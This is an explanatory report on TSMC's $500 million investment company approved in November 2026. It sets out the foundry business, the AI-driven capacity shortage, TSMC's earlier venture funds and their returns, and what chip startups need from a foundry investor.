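# TSMC's $500 million fund for the chip industry

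## How contract chipmaking works and why a chipmaker buys shares

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest maker of chips that other companies design. On 10 November 2026 its board approved up to $500 million for a new investment company, which will buy stakes in semiconductor firms and related businesses. At the same meeting the board agreed to invest up to $500 million in each of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, as Chen reported in *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

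A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Its customers, called chip designers or fabless companies, design and sell chips but don't own a factory, or "fab".

### One AI chip from design to data centre

Nvidia designs graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do much of the computing in large AI systems. Its engineers decide what a processor should do, describe its circuits in code, and use specialised software to turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell that software. Most designers license some of their circuits as ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from Arm or clock circuits from Silicon Creations, and firms like GUC and Alchip in Taiwan will do part of the design work for a fee. All of these companies joined the alliance that TSMC (2022) set up around its packaging technologies.

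A chip's layout has to suit the factory that will make it. TSMC gives designers files, called process design kits, with the rules for what each of its manufacturing processes can produce. Samsung and Intel cannot make a chip laid out for a TSMC process without a long and costly redesign, so designers choose a foundry early and tend to stay with it.

When the design is ready, Nvidia sends the files to TSMC, a step called tape-out. Mistakes found after tape-out are expensive because TSMC may have to make new masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Machines project these patterns one after another onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and other machines etch, coat and clean the surface in between. TSMC buys nearly all of this equipment from upstream suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that project the patterns, and Applied Materials,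 Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make much of the rest. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. The newest few, now down to 2 nanometres, are called advanced processes, and a wafer made with one spends months in the fab.

AI processors need fast memory right beside them. In advanced packaging, TSMC sets the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer. TSMC calls its best-known version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, while Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan make substrates. Specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor also do packaging and testing, and Advantest and Teradyne build the test machines. Joe Greco, a senior vice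 president at Nvidia, said when TSMC launched the alliance that Nvidia had already used CoWoS for several generations of GPUs.

The finished processors go to Nvidia's customers, mostly companies that build servers or run data centres. Amazon's supply chain is shorter. Its Annapurna Labs team designs the Trainium AI chip, TSMC manufactures and packages it, and Amazon's cloud business uses it. In both cases TSMC sells a manufacturing service and doesn't sell processors of its own.

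### The foundry model

When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, most chip companies, including Intel, both designed and made their chips. A designer without a fab had to ask one of these companies for spare capacity, and that company could well be a rival that put its own products first. TSMC was new in offering only manufacturing. TSMC (2024) describes itself as the pioneer of this "pure-play" foundry model.

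Separating chip design from manufacturing makes economic sense because a fab costs so much that it is profitable only when it runs close to full. Few designers could fill one with their own chips, but a foundry can fill it with orders from hundreds of them. TSMC wrote in *Enabling Startups to Unleash New Semiconductor Innovation* that designers can then spend their money on design instead of on factories. It named Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek as companies it had worked with since their early days, and counted nearly 1,000 startup customers between 2000 and 2022.

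A customer has to trust its foundry because it hands over the complete design of its next product well before launch and depends on the foundry for a fair share of production capacity. A foundry that sold its own chips would have a reason to study that design or make its own chips first. TSMC's policy is to stay neutral, neither competing with its customers nor favouring some over others. This lets direct rivals such as Nvidia and AMD both use its fabs.

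IO+'s *TSMC sets up $500 million fund to back the chip ecosystem* (2026) described TSMC's older practice as filling designers' orders "without competing with or investing heavily in them". The qualifier "heavily" is needed because TSMC has had a venture capital arm since 2001. It is harder to say how larger stakes would affect the way TSMC allocates capacity, a question that matters more when capacity is short.

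### TSMC's size and the shortage of 2026

In 2023 TSMC made 11,895 different products for 528 customers and had revenue of NT$2,161.74 billion (Taiwan dollars). Revenue rose to NT$3,809.05 billion in 2025, according to TSMC (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was about NT$1,494.2 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／台積拍板了 每股配息到9元* (2026). That was about 50% more than the NT$989.92 billion that TSMC (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

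TSMC's monthly sales reached a record of about NT$586.9 billion in October 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電入手OpenAI特別股 利空還是利多？*. That is nearly $20 billion at roughly 30 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, so the $500 million for the investment company is less than one day's sales.

Several major technology companies cannot easily do without TSMC's advanced manufacturing. 自由時報's *不是魏哲家！台積電產能搶翻天 大家竟都在找「這位高層」喬產線* (October 2026) named Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI among those relying on TSMC, at a time when technology companies were competing for its capacity. Samsung and Intel are the nearest alternatives.

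TSMC's executives had been talking about the shortage for months by then. In June the chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply", as Wang reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). On 2 September Cliff Hou, a senior vice president who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, said that demand for AI had nearly doubled in six months and that he had seen nothing like it in 30 years. TSMC was working on almost 20 fabs at once and still could not keep up, according to Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026).

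Kevin Zhang, another senior vice president, spoke at a Nikkei management forum in Tokyo on 11 November, the day after the board meeting. He called the growth in AI demand parabolic and demand for advanced processes "never-ending", according to 东方财富网's *台积电资深副总裁：先进制程需求“永无止境” AI业务增长呈抛物线式上升* (2026). By this account, TSMC's customers and their own customers wanted more chips because they had come to see computing power as the most important resource of the AI era. They were also moving their designs from 5-nanometre processes towards 2-nanometre ones, which concentrates orders on the newest fabs.

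Zhang also named two bottlenecks outside TSMC, electricity and substrates, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電高層：AI需求呈拋物線式成長 熊本二階將導入3奈米*. Even if TSMC added CoWoS packaging lines, it could still lack the substrates, the boards on which the chips are mounted.

These statements come from a seller, and telling buyers that supplies are tight does a seller no harm. The setting can also affect such statements. Hou spoke again on 23 November, at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to steady confidence in the economy after market doubts about AI. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported Hou's message that the industry's growth trend had not changed, and its headline said that advanced capacity still fell short of demand.

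The spending is harder to put down to salesmanship, because a company that privately expected demand to fade would have little reason to commit so much money. TSMC's board authorises money for factories and equipment through capital appropriations, which the company usually spends over several years. The four appropriations of 2026 total about $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). The November appropriation was $40.9 billion, nearly half of it for advanced-process equipment, and it also covers advanced packaging. None of this spending helps a customer who needs wafers now, since a new fab takes years to build and equip.

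### Why buy shares at all

A company that buys shares in another becomes a part-owner. It gains if the shares rise in value, and it may also negotiate a board seat or a right to information that outsiders do not get. A strategic stake is one that the buyer holds at least partly to help its main business.

Venture capital is money that investors give young companies in exchange for shares, expecting many of the investments to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. When an operating company such as TSMC invests in startups, directly or through a fund, it is called corporate venture capital. A stake in a large, established supplier can also be strategic, but it is not venture capital. Investors in startups often wait for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange.

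A chipmaker may buy shares to find future customers early, secure supplies, learn where demand is going, or earn a return.

Zhang has said that one purpose of the fund is to find customers. TSMC wants to back startups that could become the next Nvidia or Broadcom, according to DIGITIMES's *張曉強：台積設5億美元基金挖掘下一個晶片大廠 押注AI基建正循環* (2026). A chip designer tends to stay with the foundry it started with, so a small customer today can become a large one for many years. Credo, which makes high-speed connections for data centres, is a modest example from TSMC's article on startups. It began in 2008, grew on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, listed on Nasdaq in January 2022 and was by then planning a 5-nanometre design.

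But Credo's chief executive credited technical support and responsiveness, which TSMC can offer without owning shares. Many startups would come to TSMC anyway, because so few other companies can make advanced chips. A stake makes the most difference for a company that might otherwise run out of money before its first tape-out.

With supplies, TSMC is the customer. Suppose a substrate maker hesitates to build a new plant for fear that the AI boom will end before the plant pays for itself. TSMC could promise to buy the output, or pay for some of it in advance. It could also buy newly issued shares, which would give the supplier cash it never has to repay and shift part of the risk to TSMC. But shares alone would not guarantee delivery, because the supplier could still sell to whoever pays most unless it had also signed a supply contract.

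The case for investing in order to learn starts with the size of TSMC's factory budget. TSMC has to decide on fabs years before it knows what customers will order, and a wrong guess leaves it with idle machines or with customers it has to turn away. It already plans future capacity with its customers and with their customers, Wei said in July 2026 (Chen, *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*, 2026).

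林 (2026), in *台積電董事會決議 Q3 配息調升至 9 元新高*, saw the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as a further step in that direction, a way to learn directly what future AI models will require of chips and manufacturing processes. It is less clear how much a shareholding adds. A large buyer that needs capacity already has every reason to tell TSMC its plans. A startup with an unusual design, years away from a big order, is more likely to know something TSMC would not otherwise hear.

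The financial return can hardly be the main reason for a company this profitable to buy shares. TSMC (2026) reported net income of NT$706.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $23.6 billion at the same round exchange rate. If the investment company spent its full $500 million and the holdings tripled in value, the gain of $1 billion would equal about 4 per cent of that quarter's profit. Considering the return still helps TSMC choose investments, because a startup that no purely financial investor would back is unlikely to grow into a big customer.

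The motives can also conflict. TSMC wants low prices for the substrates it buys, but if it owned part of a substrate maker, it would profit from high ones. When an IPO brings a good price, an investor interested only in the return would sell, but a foundry that values the relationship or the information may prefer to keep its shares.

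## The $500 million investment company approved in November 2026

TSMC gave none of these reasons when it announced the investment company. Its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission described it only as a company for strategic investments in the semiconductor industry and the related ecosystem, IO+ reported. Most public information about its purpose comes from Kevin Zhang, who talked to reporters in Japan three days after the board met.

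### What the board approved

黃 (2026), in *台積電重大宣布！Q3每股配息9元 再砸最多10億美元入股OpenAI、Anthropic*, reported that on 10 November TSMC's board approved up to $500 million for the investment company. The board specified its field of business but left the choice of companies to invest in for later. It also approved buying up to $500 million each of Anthropic common shares and OpenAI preferred shares.

TSMC's board has approved earlier stakes individually. At a special meeting on 12 September 2023, it approved the purchase of 10 per cent of IMS Nanofabrication, which makes mask-writing equipment, for no more than $432.8 million, and of up to $100 million of shares in Arm (TSMC, 2023). The directors made these decisions themselves because TSMC's *Board Structure* reserves matters such as investments, capital appropriations and dividends for them.

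That procedure suits a few large purchases but is clumsy for startups, which may need an answer within weeks and may want only a few million dollars. A company with its own capital could presumably make small investments without a TSMC board meeting for each one. TSMC has not published what size of deal, if any, would still need board approval.

An investment company is an ordinary company whose business is holding shares in other companies. News reports mostly call TSMC's a fund, which suggests a somewhat different arrangement. A typical venture capital fund is a partnership that lasts about ten years. Outside investors promise the money, and a management firm chooses the investments in return for a fee and a share of the profits. Newtalk's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司！拆解護國神山兩路策略 押寶下一個「類輝達」* (2026) called TSMC's company a new investment subsidiary, meaning that TSMC controls it. If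 TSMC is also the only shareholder, no outside investor can demand money back by a fixed date, so the company could keep a stake for as long as TSMC found it useful, even after a venture fund would have had to sell.

### What Kevin Zhang added

Zhang is TSMC's senior vice president for global business and deputy co-chief operating officer. According to Newtalk, he told foreign media on 13 November that the stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would strengthen an AI ecosystem that includes TSMC. He said the investment company had the separate job of finding the next Nvidia, which he expected to involve working alongside startups for many years.

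According to AiSeek's *TSMC plans $500 million fund, extending investments to upstream partners* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, Zhang also said that TSMC wanted a formal structure for its investing and wanted to include upstream suppliers as well as direct customers. He said that $500 million was the initial size and that TSMC could enlarge the fund if necessary. He added that its existing fund had earned excellent returns.

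These details need some caution because the summary contains mistakes. It attributes the remarks to a "Hsiao Chiang-ching", apparently a garbled version of Zhang's name. (His given name, 曉強, is spelled Hsiao-chiang in an older system.) The remark about suppliers is still plausible, since the board's phrase "related ecosystem" is broad enough to include them. The board's wording gives no similar support to Zhang's remark that TSMC could add money to the fund, but that remark is modest for an executive of such a rich company and commits TSMC to nothing.

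Zhang's other remarks don't bind the investment company either. The board's decision would allow it to put all its money into established equipment makers. His account is still the best available evidence of what TSMC intends, and it points to two different kinds of investment, in startups and in suppliers. A startup that might become the next Nvidia could later buy wafers from TSMC, which would look for an unusual design and a team able to finish it. With a supplier, TSMC would care more about whether the company can deliver enough of something it already makes. An investment team good at judging chip designs may know little about what a substrate plant should cost.

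### What "up to" means

The $500 million is a limit on what TSMC's management may spend without going back to the board. The approval doesn't itself transfer any money, and management need not use the full amount, as 黃 pointed out about the investments approved that day. TSMC often words its approvals as limits, so the wording doesn't suggest that the directors had doubts about the investment company.

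TSMC can spend very close to a limit when it knows exactly what it is buying. On 19 November it announced that a subsidiary, TSMC Partners, had bought about 6.02 million Anthropic shares at $83 each, according to 钛媒体's *台积电子公司斥资5亿美元认购Anthropic股票*. The total was $499,999,968, just $32 below the $500 million limit.

The investment company's $500 million is a round number, not a set price, and the amount TSMC spends will depend on how many suitable companies it finds and how much they cost. A slow start would not mean that TSMC had changed its mind, because venture investors commonly spread their first purchases over several years and hold back part of the money for companies that need more later.

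The ceiling also applies to the money that TSMC uses to set up the company, not to the total the company can invest. Suppose the company buys a stake for $20 million and later sells it for $60 million. If TSMC lets it keep the proceeds, it can put all $60 million into other businesses. Over a decade, its purchases could add up to more than $500 million without any new money from TSMC. Enlarging the company with more capital from TSMC, as Zhang described, would presumably take another board decision.

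### From approval to a first investment

Before the investment company can buy anything, TSMC has to choose a country, register the company there, appoint directors and pay in some capital. It can pay in instalments as the company finds uses for the money.

The company then looks for investments. An investor interested in a chip startup normally examines its technology, patents, accounts and likely customers, which is called due diligence. If the results are good, the two sides negotiate the price of the shares and the rights that come with them. Several investors often buy shares in the same funding round, and one of them, the lead investor, usually negotiates the terms that the rest accept. TSMC could move faster by joining rounds that others lead, but it would have less say over the terms.

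Governments may also have to give their approval. In a recent example from Taiwan, TSMC's board approved an injection of up to $20 billion into its wholly owned subsidiary TSMC Arizona on 12 May 2026, according to TSMC's list of that day's resolutions. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026) reported that Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs said on 2 July, just over seven weeks later, that it had approved the full $20 billion. Han (2026), in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, named the Department of Investment Review as the responsible body.

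It is unclear whether the investment company needs the same approval, and this may depend on where TSMC registers it. If TSMC registers it in the United States or Singapore, it would be sending capital to a foreign subsidiary, much as it did with Arizona. For a company registered in Taiwan, the question would arise only when it bought shares abroad. The Arizona injection was also 40 times as large and paid for factories, so officials might treat a portfolio of small shareholdings differently.

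The startup's own government can also be an obstacle. Many chip design startups are American, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign company's minority investment in a business with sensitive technology, particularly if the investor gets a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information. A purely passive stake would clear review more easily, but it would give TSMC less of the early knowledge that makes a strategic stake worth having.

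TSMC announced the Anthropic purchase only nine days after board approval. It already had a subsidiary to hold the shares and had chosen the target, and Anthropic's IPO set the price. The investment company starts with none of these advantages, so its first purchase could take many months.

### How large the sum is for TSMC

TSMC's third-quarter revenue of about NT$1,494.2 billion averaged about NT$16.2 billion a day over 92 days. At a round rate of 30 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, the $500 million ceiling is NT$15 billion, or about 22 hours of revenue. The ceiling would exceed a day's revenue only if the Taiwan dollar were weaker than about 32.5 to the US dollar.

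Profit is a better measure of what a company can afford to lose. TSMC earned about NT$763.1 billion after tax in the quarter, according to 黃, or NT$8.3 billion a day. Losing the whole $500 million would cost TSMC less than two days' profit.

The $500 million is also only about 1.2 per cent of the $40.9 billion capital appropriation that the board approved the same day. The comparison is rough, because the appropriation also covers the 2027 budgets for research and development, routine capital spending and leased assets, and is not a forecast of what TSMC will spend that year.

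Even the board's increase in the quarterly dividend, from NT$7 to NT$9 a share, costs more than the combined ceiling for Anthropic, OpenAI and the investment company. TSMC's profit and its earnings of NT$29.43 a share imply about 25.9 billion shares, so the extra NT$2 costs about NT$52 billion, or $1.7 billion at NT$30 to the dollar. TSMC will pay that every quarter if it keeps the dividend at the new level.

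A company with TSMC's profits could approve $500 million as an experiment and hardly notice if it failed, so outsiders can infer very little from the sum about how important the plan is to TSMC. IO+ saw the new vehicle as more ambitious, partly because it is roughly three times the size of an earlier TSMC-backed venture fund. That is a fair comparison between funds, but the people TSMC assigns to the work and the time its engineers spend with the startups would be better signs of commitment.

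The $500 million would pay for 25 stakes of $20 million each in young companies. But a single investment in an established supplier, on the scale of the 10 per cent stake in IMS, could take $432.8 million and leave $67.2 million for everything else. If TSMC means to invest seriously in large suppliers as well as startups, it will probably need the extra money that Zhang mentioned.

### The $1.5 billion and $1.7 billion totals

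Press reports give different totals for TSMC's investment plans. A headline figure of $1 billion covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. 黃 added the investment company to reach $1.5 billion, and AiSeek also included TSMC's 2021 Emerging Fund for startups, for a total of $1.7 billion.

| Item | Maximum amount | Part of the $1.5 billion | Part of the $1.7 billion |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|
| Anthropic shares | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
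| OpenAI shares | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| Investment company | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 Emerging Fund | about $200 million | No | Yes |

AiSeek's summary also wrongly treats the "new fund" and the "investment firm" as two separate vehicles, each worth $500 million. They must be the same vehicle, because the summary's total of $1.7 billion includes only one $500 million investment. Including two would bring the total to $2.2 billion. Newtalk likewise reported that Zhang was explaining the new investment subsidiary when he spoke of searching for the next Nvidia, and it mentioned no second fund.

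TSMC's new money for chip startups and suppliers is the investment company's $500 million, not the $1.5 billion or $1.7 billion total. Two-thirds of the $1.5 billion is for AI developers that already rank among the most valuable private or newly listed companies in the world. The $1.7 billion combines the new approvals with money that TSMC set aside five years earlier.

### What TSMC left open

As of 11 November, TSMC had not named any target companies or explained how quickly it would invest, according to IO+. Its filing described the investment company only briefly, without giving its name, its location or the people who would run it.

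Who manages the fund could matter as much as what it invests in. TSMC could hire an experienced venture capital team, which would know how to price a startup and when to stop funding a failing one. Or it could use its own staff, who know far more about manufacturing and can quickly tell whether a design is practical. Zhang works in global business, the side of TSMC that deals with customers. If the investment team reports to him, it will probably favor companies that could become customers, whereas a team under the purchasing department would have more reason to look for suppliers.

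It is also unclear how large the stakes will be. With 2 or 3 per cent of a startup, TSMC would be one investor among many. Under international accounting rules, an investor with 20 per cent is generally presumed to have significant influence, and must then include its share of the startup's profits or losses in its own results. At that size, the startup's other customers and investors might also start to see it as a TSMC company.

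Even a small shareholder can gain influence by negotiating a board seat, the right to attend board meetings as a non-voting observer, or advance notice of any offer to buy the company. TSMC has not said which of these rights it will seek, or whether startups that take its money must also have their chips made at TSMC. That requirement would secure the future orders Zhang hopes for, but it might deter founders who want the option of using Samsung or Intel as a second manufacturer.

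Some of this may become public only gradually. TSMC itself announced the Anthropic purchase, but the public might first learn of a $10 million stake in a private startup when the startup publishes a list of its new investors.

The investment company's relationship to TSMC's older funds is also unsettled. It could take over their holdings, replace them for new deals, or operate alongside them with larger sums. Zhang's wish for a more formal structure is consistent with all three. If the company and the older funds operate alongside each other, TSMC will have to decide which of them invests in a promising startup, and founders may have to work out which part of TSMC to approach.

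## TSMC's earlier venture funds, from VentureTech Alliance to the 2021 Emerging Fund

TSMC founded VentureTech Alliance in 2001 to invest in young chip companies. VentureTech is a management firm, and the money it invests is held in separate funds that TSMC owns almost entirely. TechNode's *TSMC invests nearly 100 million into three US chip startups* (2023) loosely calls VentureTech TSMC's venture capital arm.

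### How VentureTech Alliance works

The funds are limited partnerships, in which investors normally have no vote on individual deals. An early TSMC annual report lists the company's first venture fund, the Emerging Alliance Fund, as a Cayman Islands partnership in which TSMC held 99.5 per cent. TSMC held 98 per cent of VentureTech Alliance Fund II and of Fund III.

Kai Tsang is VentureTech's managing partner, according to MergerLinks' *VentureTech Alliance*. Massinvestor's directory entry *VentureTech Alliance* lists the firm's typical first investment as $1 million to $3 million and describes its investing as independent of its partnership with TSMC.

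That independence is limited because a manager who gets 98 per cent of a fund's money from one company will want that company to finance the next fund too. But the arrangement lets founders negotiate with professional investors rather than with the people who will later quote them a price for wafers.

A venture fund normally calls for cash when it finds something to buy and pays cash back when it sells, so the amounts that TSMC reports having in each fund rise and fall:

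| Fund | Owner | End of 2020 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VentureTech Alliance Fund II | TSMC, 98% | $3.2 million | $0.3 million | liquidated |
| VentureTech Alliance Fund III | TSMC, 98% | $94.6 million | $66.1 million | liquidated |
| Growth Fund | Fund III, 100% | $2.5 million | $1.2 million | liquidated |
| Emerging Fund | TSMC, 99.9% | not yet set up | $88.0 million | $98.6 million |

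These figures come from TSMC's annual reports for 2020, 2024 and 2025. The Growth Fund's money came out of Fund III, so adding the two would count it twice.

### Whether the $165 million and $200 million funds are the same

News reports describe a VentureTech fund of about $165 million and a 2021 fund of about $200 million. These figures refer to different things, though they are close enough to be mistaken for conflicting reports of one fund. Massinvestor's entry says VentureTech manages "funds totaling $165 million", so that figure is the sum of several partnerships. TechNode and IO+ reported it as the size of a single fund.

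The Emerging Fund is a separate partnership. TSMC's board approved it on 10 November 2020, and it legally came into existence 11 weeks later, on 27 January 2021. The board approved the new investment company on 10 November 2026, so at the same pace that company would exist by late January 2027.

It is less clear who runs the Emerging Fund, but the evidence suggests VentureTech does. TSMC finished liquidating Funds II and III in 2025, yet StartupIntros' *VentureTech Alliance* lists the firm in funding rounds for Celestial AI in August 2025, Movandi in October 2025 and Eridu in March 2026. VentureTech's money for the Eridu round must have come from another source, and the Emerging Fund was the only startup fund left among TSMC's subsidiaries.

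A deal involving Celestial AI also suggests that VentureTech may manage the Emerging Fund. Marvell, a large chip designer, agreed in December 2025 to buy Celestial AI, partly with Marvell shares. By May 2026 the Emerging Fund had Marvell shares to sell, although it had held none at the end of 2022. If VentureTech manages the fund, the $165 million may include some of the same money as the $200 million, even though the legal entities are separate.

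The $200 million looks like a ceiling. By the end of 2025, nearly five years after the start, TSMC had $98.6 million in the fund, about half the reported size. It may have paid in more and received some back, but on these figures the fund took in roughly $20 million a year. At that rate, a $500 million company would take 25 years to invest its money, so TSMC must be planning to invest faster or make larger purchases, perhaps in suppliers.

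### What the Emerging Fund bought

TSMC created the fund to help startups use its advanced processes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In*, which draws on Zhang's interview with Nikkei Asia. At the end of 2022 the fund held stakes in seven companies, worth $33.2 million together:

| Company | Main product | Value at end of 2022 |
|---|---|---:|
| Astera Labs | Chips that connect parts of an AI server | $9.7 million |
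| Credo | High-speed data-centre connections | $6.5 million |
| Empower Semiconductor | Power-control chips | $5.0 million |
| EdgeQ | Chips for mobile base stations | $4.0 million |
| Kinara | AI processors for small devices | $3.0 million |
| NeuReality | Chips for running AI models in servers | $3.0 million |
| Rivos | Server processors | $2.0 million |

The values are from TSMC's 2022 annual report. The EdgeQ investment was a convertible bond, a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. Startups often borrow this way when they and their investors prefer not to set a share price yet.

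The Emerging Fund invested in seven companies, while TSMC counted nearly 1,000 startup customers between 2000 and 2022. Nearly all of those customers had their chips made without selling shares to the fund.

The Emerging Fund invested in Credo late. The company was about 13 years old and already well established at TSMC when the fund was set up, so the shareholding can't have created the manufacturing relationship, though it may have strengthened it.

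### Monolithic Power Systems

Monolithic Power Systems designs chips that supply processors with electricity at the right voltage. Industry veteran Wu Jin-rong told Newtalk that a venture fund belonging to one of TSMC's investment subsidiaries held shares in the company in 2008. Monolithic also developed chips with Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry that TSMC partly owns. Vanguard uses older manufacturing processes, which suit power chips well because such chips must handle high currents and gain little from tiny transistors.

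Monolithic Power moved early into power modules for GPUs, so it was well placed when companies began buying AI servers in huge numbers. Its revenue reached a record $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 63 per cent from a year earlier. Wu cited the company as an example of TSMC's old strategy of finding promising customers before they grow large.

Monolithic Power is an awkward example of startup investing, though, because it had been listed on Nasdaq since 2004. By 2008 it could raise money from the public and hardly depended on a foundry's venture fund. Its success with AI servers also came some 15 years later and is hard to credit to a small shareholding.

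TSMC may not have made much money from its Monolithic Power shares either. At the end of 2022, just as the AI boom was beginning, none of Fund III, the Growth Fund or the Emerging Fund held the company, so whichever fund had owned the stake had probably sold it. If TSMC did profit from the relationship during the boom, it was more likely through manufacturing orders, some of which would have gone to Vanguard.

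### Ayar Labs and the startups of 2023

Ayar Labs makes optical links, which carry data between chips as light. Large AI models run on many processors that must constantly exchange data. Faster signals fade sooner over copper wires and take more power to send, so an optical link placed beside the processor could let designers connect more chips over longer distances.

In June 2023, TechNode reported that VentureTech had invested in Ayar Labs, SiMa.ai and Ethernovia. SiMa.ai designs AI chips for machines such as robots, drones and security cameras. Ethernovia makes chips that carry data inside cars.

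The nearly $100 million in TechNode's headline makes more sense as the total the three startups raised from all their investors than as TSMC's own investment, which the headline implies. An investment that large would have been more than half of the money VentureTech managed, and the firm usually starts with $1 million to $3 million.

Ayar Labs is an unusual investment for TSMC because the startup developed its early optical chips with GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that competes with TSMC in older processes. TSMC has since developed its own technology for joining optical and electronic chips, so it has good reason to want Ayar Labs as a customer. A stake lets TSMC stay close to the company and learn what designers of optical links will need from a foundry, but it doesn't oblige Ayar Labs to move its production.

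Newtalk describes Ayar Labs as a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion. VentureTech's gain remains on paper until it sells its shares, for example after an IPO or in an acquisition. A larger company has already acquired Celestial AI, which VentureTech also backed and which competes with Ayar Labs in optical links. Backing both makes sense for a foundry, which can manufacture chips for whichever company wins, but founders may be less comfortable with an investor that also owns part of a rival.

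### Money in other firms' funds

TSMC has also invested in funds alongside other investors. Ando (2010) reported in *TSMC invests China VC fund* that TSMC had government approval to put $5 million into a fund for Chinese chip design startups. This was probably the fund described in AVCJ's *TSMC invests Walden fund*. Walden International, the venture firm of Lip-Bu Tan, who later became chief executive of Intel, managed that fund and was seeking 500 million yuan for it, then about $73 million. TSMC invested through TSMC Partners, the subsidiary that bought the Anthropic shares in 2026.

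The approval is a useful precedent for the new investment company because it shows that Taiwan's Investment Commission has reviewed sums as small as $5 million. But the precedent is imperfect, since Taiwan has long treated investments in China more strictly than those elsewhere.

In 2024 TSMC backed a $300 million fund from the US firm Matter Venture Partners, alongside the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and the Japanese trading house Sojitz. Okudaira (2024) spoke to the fund's managing partner, Wen Hsieh, and reported in *TSMC-backed U.S. fund targets chip, robotics, other hardware startups* that it looks for startups in chips, robotics and other hardware.

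An outside fund lets TSMC see many startups for little money and work, but it gives TSMC less influence over what the fund buys, and TSMC shares whatever it learns with the other investors. StartupIntros names Hsieh among the lead investors in Eridu's $200 million round of March 2026 and also lists VentureTech in that round, so TSMC may have an interest in Eridu through two funds.

### Were the returns exceptional?

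Zhang called the Emerging Fund's returns "exceptional", by Parekh's account. He gave no percentage, but TSMC's accounts allow a partial check.

At the end of 2025 the fund had net assets of NT$4.15 billion (about $132 million) against paid-in capital of NT$3.10 billion (about $98.7 million), according to TSMC. That is a gain of 34 per cent, or about 6 per cent a year if the partners had paid in everything in January 2021. They paid it in gradually, so the true rate is higher, but on these figures alone the fund still looks like a decent but not exceptional investment.

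The calculation leaves out any profits the fund already paid to TSMC. Even a successful fund looks smaller after it sells its best holding and hands over the proceeds. Zhang may have been thinking of such sales. Without a record of the payments, nobody outside TSMC can calculate the full return.

The fund's reported profit is no better as a guide. It was NT$158 million (about $5 million) in 2025, but TSMC records changes in the value of most of these shares directly in shareholders' equity, not in profit, even when the fund sells. PR Times' *【TSMC】Announcement by the Company on Behalf of its Subsidiary, Emerging Fund, L.P* (2026) gives an example from May 2026. The fund had sold Marvell shares for $10 million, twice their value in the books, which added $5 million to retained earnings and nothing to profit. If the fund received those shares in exchange for Celestial AI shares, it may have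 made a further gain on the exchange.

Astera Labs is the most likely source of a very large return. According to TSMC, the Growth Fund valued its stake at about $0.25 million at the end of 2020 and at $4.1 million two years later, though some of the increase may reflect additional purchases. Astera listed on Nasdaq in March 2024 at a value of about $5.5 billion. The Emerging Fund had held more than twice as many Astera shares as the Growth Fund.

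Some investments were disappointing. Over the same two years, the Growth Fund's stake in CNEX Labs fell in value from $0.48 million to $0.17 million. Fund III's 14 per cent stake in LiquidLeds Lighting was worth only $0.8 million at both dates.

At the end of 2020, Fund III and the Growth Fund together held investments worth less than $8 million, while TSMC still had $94.6 million of capital in Fund III. Some of the difference could be cash, or capital that Fund III had already offset by paying out profits from earlier sales. It could equally be losses on failed startups. Zhang was praising the 2021 fund, which invested just before the AI boom made connection chips valuable. A fund that starts in 2027 will have to buy at the higher prices that followed.

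## What a young chip designer needs and what a TSMC investment can supply

A startup that designs an AI chip on an advanced process typically spends about three years and hundreds of millions of dollars before it can sell the chip in volume. Many investors can supply money, but a foundry can also supply engineering help and manufacturing. TSMC already sells both to companies in which it owns no shares.

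### From the first engineers to a test chip

Engineers are the largest early expense. Design work before tape-out takes 12 to 24 months for chips on 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). About 65 per cent of that time goes into verification, or checking in simulation that the design works before paying to make it. Hiring the team takes extra time, and about 53 per cent of semiconductor companies have trouble finding engineers who know the most advanced design software, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

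Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that large chip designers spend $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer each year on design software, licensed circuit blocks and verification. Software makers negotiate every contract privately, and a startup has little bargaining power. It can avoid some fixed costs by renting software through the cloud and paying for what it uses. Synopsys (2026) promoted this option to startups and their investors at an event in May.

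Licensed blocks save time because the seller has already tested them. In most modern chips, the company's own engineers write only 20 to 30 per cent of the circuit code from scratch, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). An established designer can take much of the rest from its earlier chips. A startup has none, so it has to license blocks such as memory controllers or spend months writing its own.

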